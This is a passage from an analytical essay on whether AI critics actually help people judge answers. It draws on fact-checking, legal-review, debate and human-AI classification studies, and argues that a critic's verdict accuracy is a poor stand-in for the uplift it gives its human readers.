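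The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and asked people about the rest. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Unaided raters in the main experiment were right 69.3% of the time. Nine other groups, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's output.

Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only form of help that significantly raised their accuracy, to 73.3%. When the reasoning, the verdict or the confidence level was added, raters were not significantly more accurate than without help.

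Splitting the results by whether the AI was right explains why. When the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, the same information made them significantly worse than unaided raters. The quotations alone helped less when the AI was right (79.3%), but they did no harm when it was wrong.

This suggests a simple way to write uplift. If $a$ is the share of items on which the critic's verdict is right, $g$ is the average gain in people's accuracy on those items, and $h$ is the average loss on the others, then

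$$U = a\,g - (1-a)\,h$$

Verdict accuracy measures only $a$. A critic that is right 90% of the time, adds 5 points when it is right and subtracts 30 when it is wrong has an uplift of 1.5 points. A critic that is right 80% of the time, adds 10 points when it is right and subtracts 5 when it is wrong has an uplift of 7 points. The first critic would score higher on a benchmark that tests only verdicts.

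In this experiment, the same fact-checker lay behind nearly all the forms of help, so differences in its verdict accuracy can't explain why one form helped and others didn't. A benchmark would have given them all the same score. (The exception is a debate format, which showed people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. It produced no gain either.)

The benefit also faded as the raters gained practice. In a later round with people from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the AI's whole output lowered the odds of a correct rating by about 27%.

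Practice may also account for about half of the improvement behind the study's best overall result. The study combined the AI's confident verdicts with a majority vote of people for the remaining cases. This combination was 89.3% accurate with unaided people and 91.3% accurate with people who saw the quotations, but the second group could include raters from the earlier rounds. With experienced, unaided people in the later round, the combination was 90.3% accurate.

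### Experiments with no overall gain

The two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, tested people on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, subjects in which most people can't simply recognise a wrong answer. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with the AI. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave. Half of them had also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. These arguments brought no significant overall gain, though in an exploratory analysis they helped when the AI was wrong.

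The second experiment gave people far more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their checking. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. A separate group of ten people who saw no AI output also scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers. This gives reason to doubt that GPT-4's answers helped much, but the group was too small to show that they were useless, and it wasn't randomly assigned.

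Recchia and colleagues found that doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Someone who confirms two true statements in a wrong answer may come to trust the rest of it. Critics pose the same problem, because a false objection can contain many true statements.

The checklists' failure might have been predictable from their quality. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert's research. A benchmark that scored the advice itself could have shown that it was weak, whereas GPT-4's accuracy on the underlying questions would not have.

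Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This would produce real uplift without anyone having examined the model's reasoning. (People may also have talked for longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped.)

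In that case, the model's accuracy would predict uplift well only while people know things the model doesn't and realise when they do. Those conditions become less likely as models improve.

### A court study in which assistance helped

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) found a clear benefit from AI assistance. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. In debt cases, court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check that the paperwork meets more than a dozen requirements. The researchers built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each requirement and quotes the relevant lines of the case file.

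After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed up to 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the requirements and spent 26% less time on each. The table gives the accuracy for each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
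| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

These figures allow a rough test of what predicts uplift, comparing requirements rather than critics. Across the seven rows, the assistant's accuracy correlates with the students' gain at about −0.64, because the assistant was most accurate on easy requirements, where the students had little room to improve. The assistant's lead over the unaided students correlates with their gain at about 0.87. Seven rows is a very small sample, and the second correlation is probably too high because chance errors in the students' unaided scores affect both the lead and the gain. But the opposite signs show why a critic's raw accuracy can mislead when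 tasks differ in difficulty.

The study is weaker evidence that assistance helps people catch flaws. Only 89 of the 1,428 requirement checks in each group involved a real defect. Based on the published rates, the students caught about 67 of these defects without the assistant and 75 with it, while their wrongful rejections fell from about 144 to 76. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer wrongful rejections. That is valuable in a court, but the result might not carry over where the main danger is a missed flaw.

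Showing a recommendation along with the evidence did no overall harm in this study, although it did in the later round of the fact-checking study. One likely reason is that the court assistant was more accurate than the students, while DeepMind's fact-checker was less accurate than its raters on the sentences they had to judge. The students could also check a quotation against a file they already had. Some still accepted wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students got right.

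### The critic's lead over the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines this lead more directly, using models in place of people. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. In one condition, the same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The tasks were competition programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

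The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which is an average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

| Critic and judge | Gain from critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
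| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(With a simpler prompt for the judge, the third gain fell to 7.3 points. The last two are indistinguishable from zero.)

All five critics were better at judging solutions than at solving problems, so having this advantage didn't predict which of them would help. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was also clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and the unaided judge were about equal at this, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it classifies solutions better than the judge and the judge treats its objections as claims to check.

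Five pairings are too few to establish this rule. A meaningless measure would rank the three successes above the two failures by chance one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues looked at more than one measure. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show whether either condition is enough by itself.

The judges are models, which matters most for the second condition. A model that works through a solution in its output can check every item about equally carefully, whereas people get tired and run out of time. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study checked GPT-4's answers for 20 minutes at a time and still became more confident in wrong ones. Getting people to check may not be enough if they mainly look for confirmation.

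### How a better AI can make a team worse

In the court study, the students and the assistant together usually did slightly better than either alone, which is possible only if they make different mistakes. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model what happens when the person already has much of the AI's evidence.

In the model, a person and an AI each see some clues about a yes-or-no question. Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the AI's clues that the person has also seen. Working alone, either is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone who trusts the AI fully and forgets about the overlap simply adds the two sets of evidence together. The team's accuracy is then

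$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_H+\tau_A}{\sqrt{2\,(\tau_H+\tau_A+2\lambda\tau_A)}}\right)$$

The last term in the denominator is the penalty for counting shared clues twice. If the person and the AI have both seen the same misleading clue, the person mistakes the AI's agreement for independent confirmation. Economists call this correlation neglect.

Take $\tau_H = 1$, so that the person alone is right 76.0% of the time, and let 90% of the AI's clues be ones the person has already seen:

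| $\tau_A$ | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56.3% | 75.7% |
| 0.30 | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 0.80 | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| 1.00 | 76.0% | 76.6% |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 56% to 65%, the team's falls from 75.7% to 75.1%. The AI must reach 73.6% accuracy on its own before the team does as well as the person working alone. If the 65.1%-accurate AI shared only 30% of its clues with the person, the team would be right 77.5% of the time. A test of the AI alone would give it the same score with or without this change.

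The losses in this example are small and occur only when the overlap is extreme. Kong and colleagues also applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions before and after consulting an AI. They estimated the overlap at only 7% to 13%. People also gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. With trust that low, the model predicts harm only when the overlap exceeds about 86%. The result shows that a better AI can hurt a team, but nothing in the ChatBench data suggests that this is common.

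Of these studies, ChatBench also comes closest to comparing uplift between systems with different scores, though its systems gave answers rather than critiques. It randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, which answered 88.4% of the analysed questions correctly, or Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 78.7% correctly. Compared with working alone, people's accuracy rose by 8.1 points more with GPT-4o than with Llama. The more accurate system gave more uplift, but two systems are too few to show how strong the relationship is. People using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

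A critic helps less when it finds flaws the reader would have found anyway, even if the reader makes no mistake in combining the evidence. Suppose an unaided reader finds 60 of 100 flaws and can confirm any real flaw that a critic points out. One critic finds 70 flaws, of which the reader would have found 55, so it adds 15. Another finds 50, of which the reader would have found 20, so it adds 30. The second critic has a lower catch rate but helps the reader find twice as many additional flaws. A benchmark could measure this by recording which flaws people find unaided and reporting a critic's catch rate on the rest. Yang and colleagues' code-review benchmark already allows a similar measurement, because the human reviewers missed half of its bugs.

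### Is verdict accuracy a fair first filter?

Many developers would accept that verdict accuracy doesn't measure uplift but still defend it as a first filter. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones is unlikely to help anyone else tell them apart, and a benchmark can rule out such a critic for a few dollars. Elasky and colleagues' results support this view, since both critics that were no better than their judges failed to help. The larger gain with GPT-4o on ChatBench also supports it.

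However, a critic can help people even when its verdicts are less accurate than theirs. DeepMind's fact-checker gave worse verdicts than the raters on the low-confidence sentences, yet its quotations raised the raters' accuracy. A filter that compared only verdicts would have rejected it. Verdict accuracy is a better requirement for critics that tell people what to conclude than for those that find evidence and leave the conclusion to the reader.

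The filter's pass mark also depends on how accurate readers are without the critic. A critic with 80% accuracy might help a novice who is right 60% of the time but make an expert who is right 90% of the time less accurate. To set the pass mark, a developer would have to measure the intended readers' unaided accuracy on the same items. Most critique benchmarks don't report this figure, although collecting it would cost far less than a full trial.

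A benchmark score can be useful before anyone has tested the critic with people, because even a rough indication of which critics are no better than guessing saves money on trials. Human trials also have validity problems, because their results apply to particular people under particular conditions. The quotations helped DeepMind's raters in one round but not in a later one. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, the checklists significantly lowered accuracy in the first wave of participants but not in the second, after the researchers had changed the instructions and added a bonus for right answers.

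Trials are much easier to justify when a developer has to choose between critics that have all passed the filter. Their verdict accuracy may differ by only a few points, while the way they present their findings can change whether they help at all. A small trial could compare two or three of these critics on a few hundred answers each, using the intended readers and format. It would be too small to detect a difference of a few points, but it could reveal a critic that makes readers substantially worse at judging answers.
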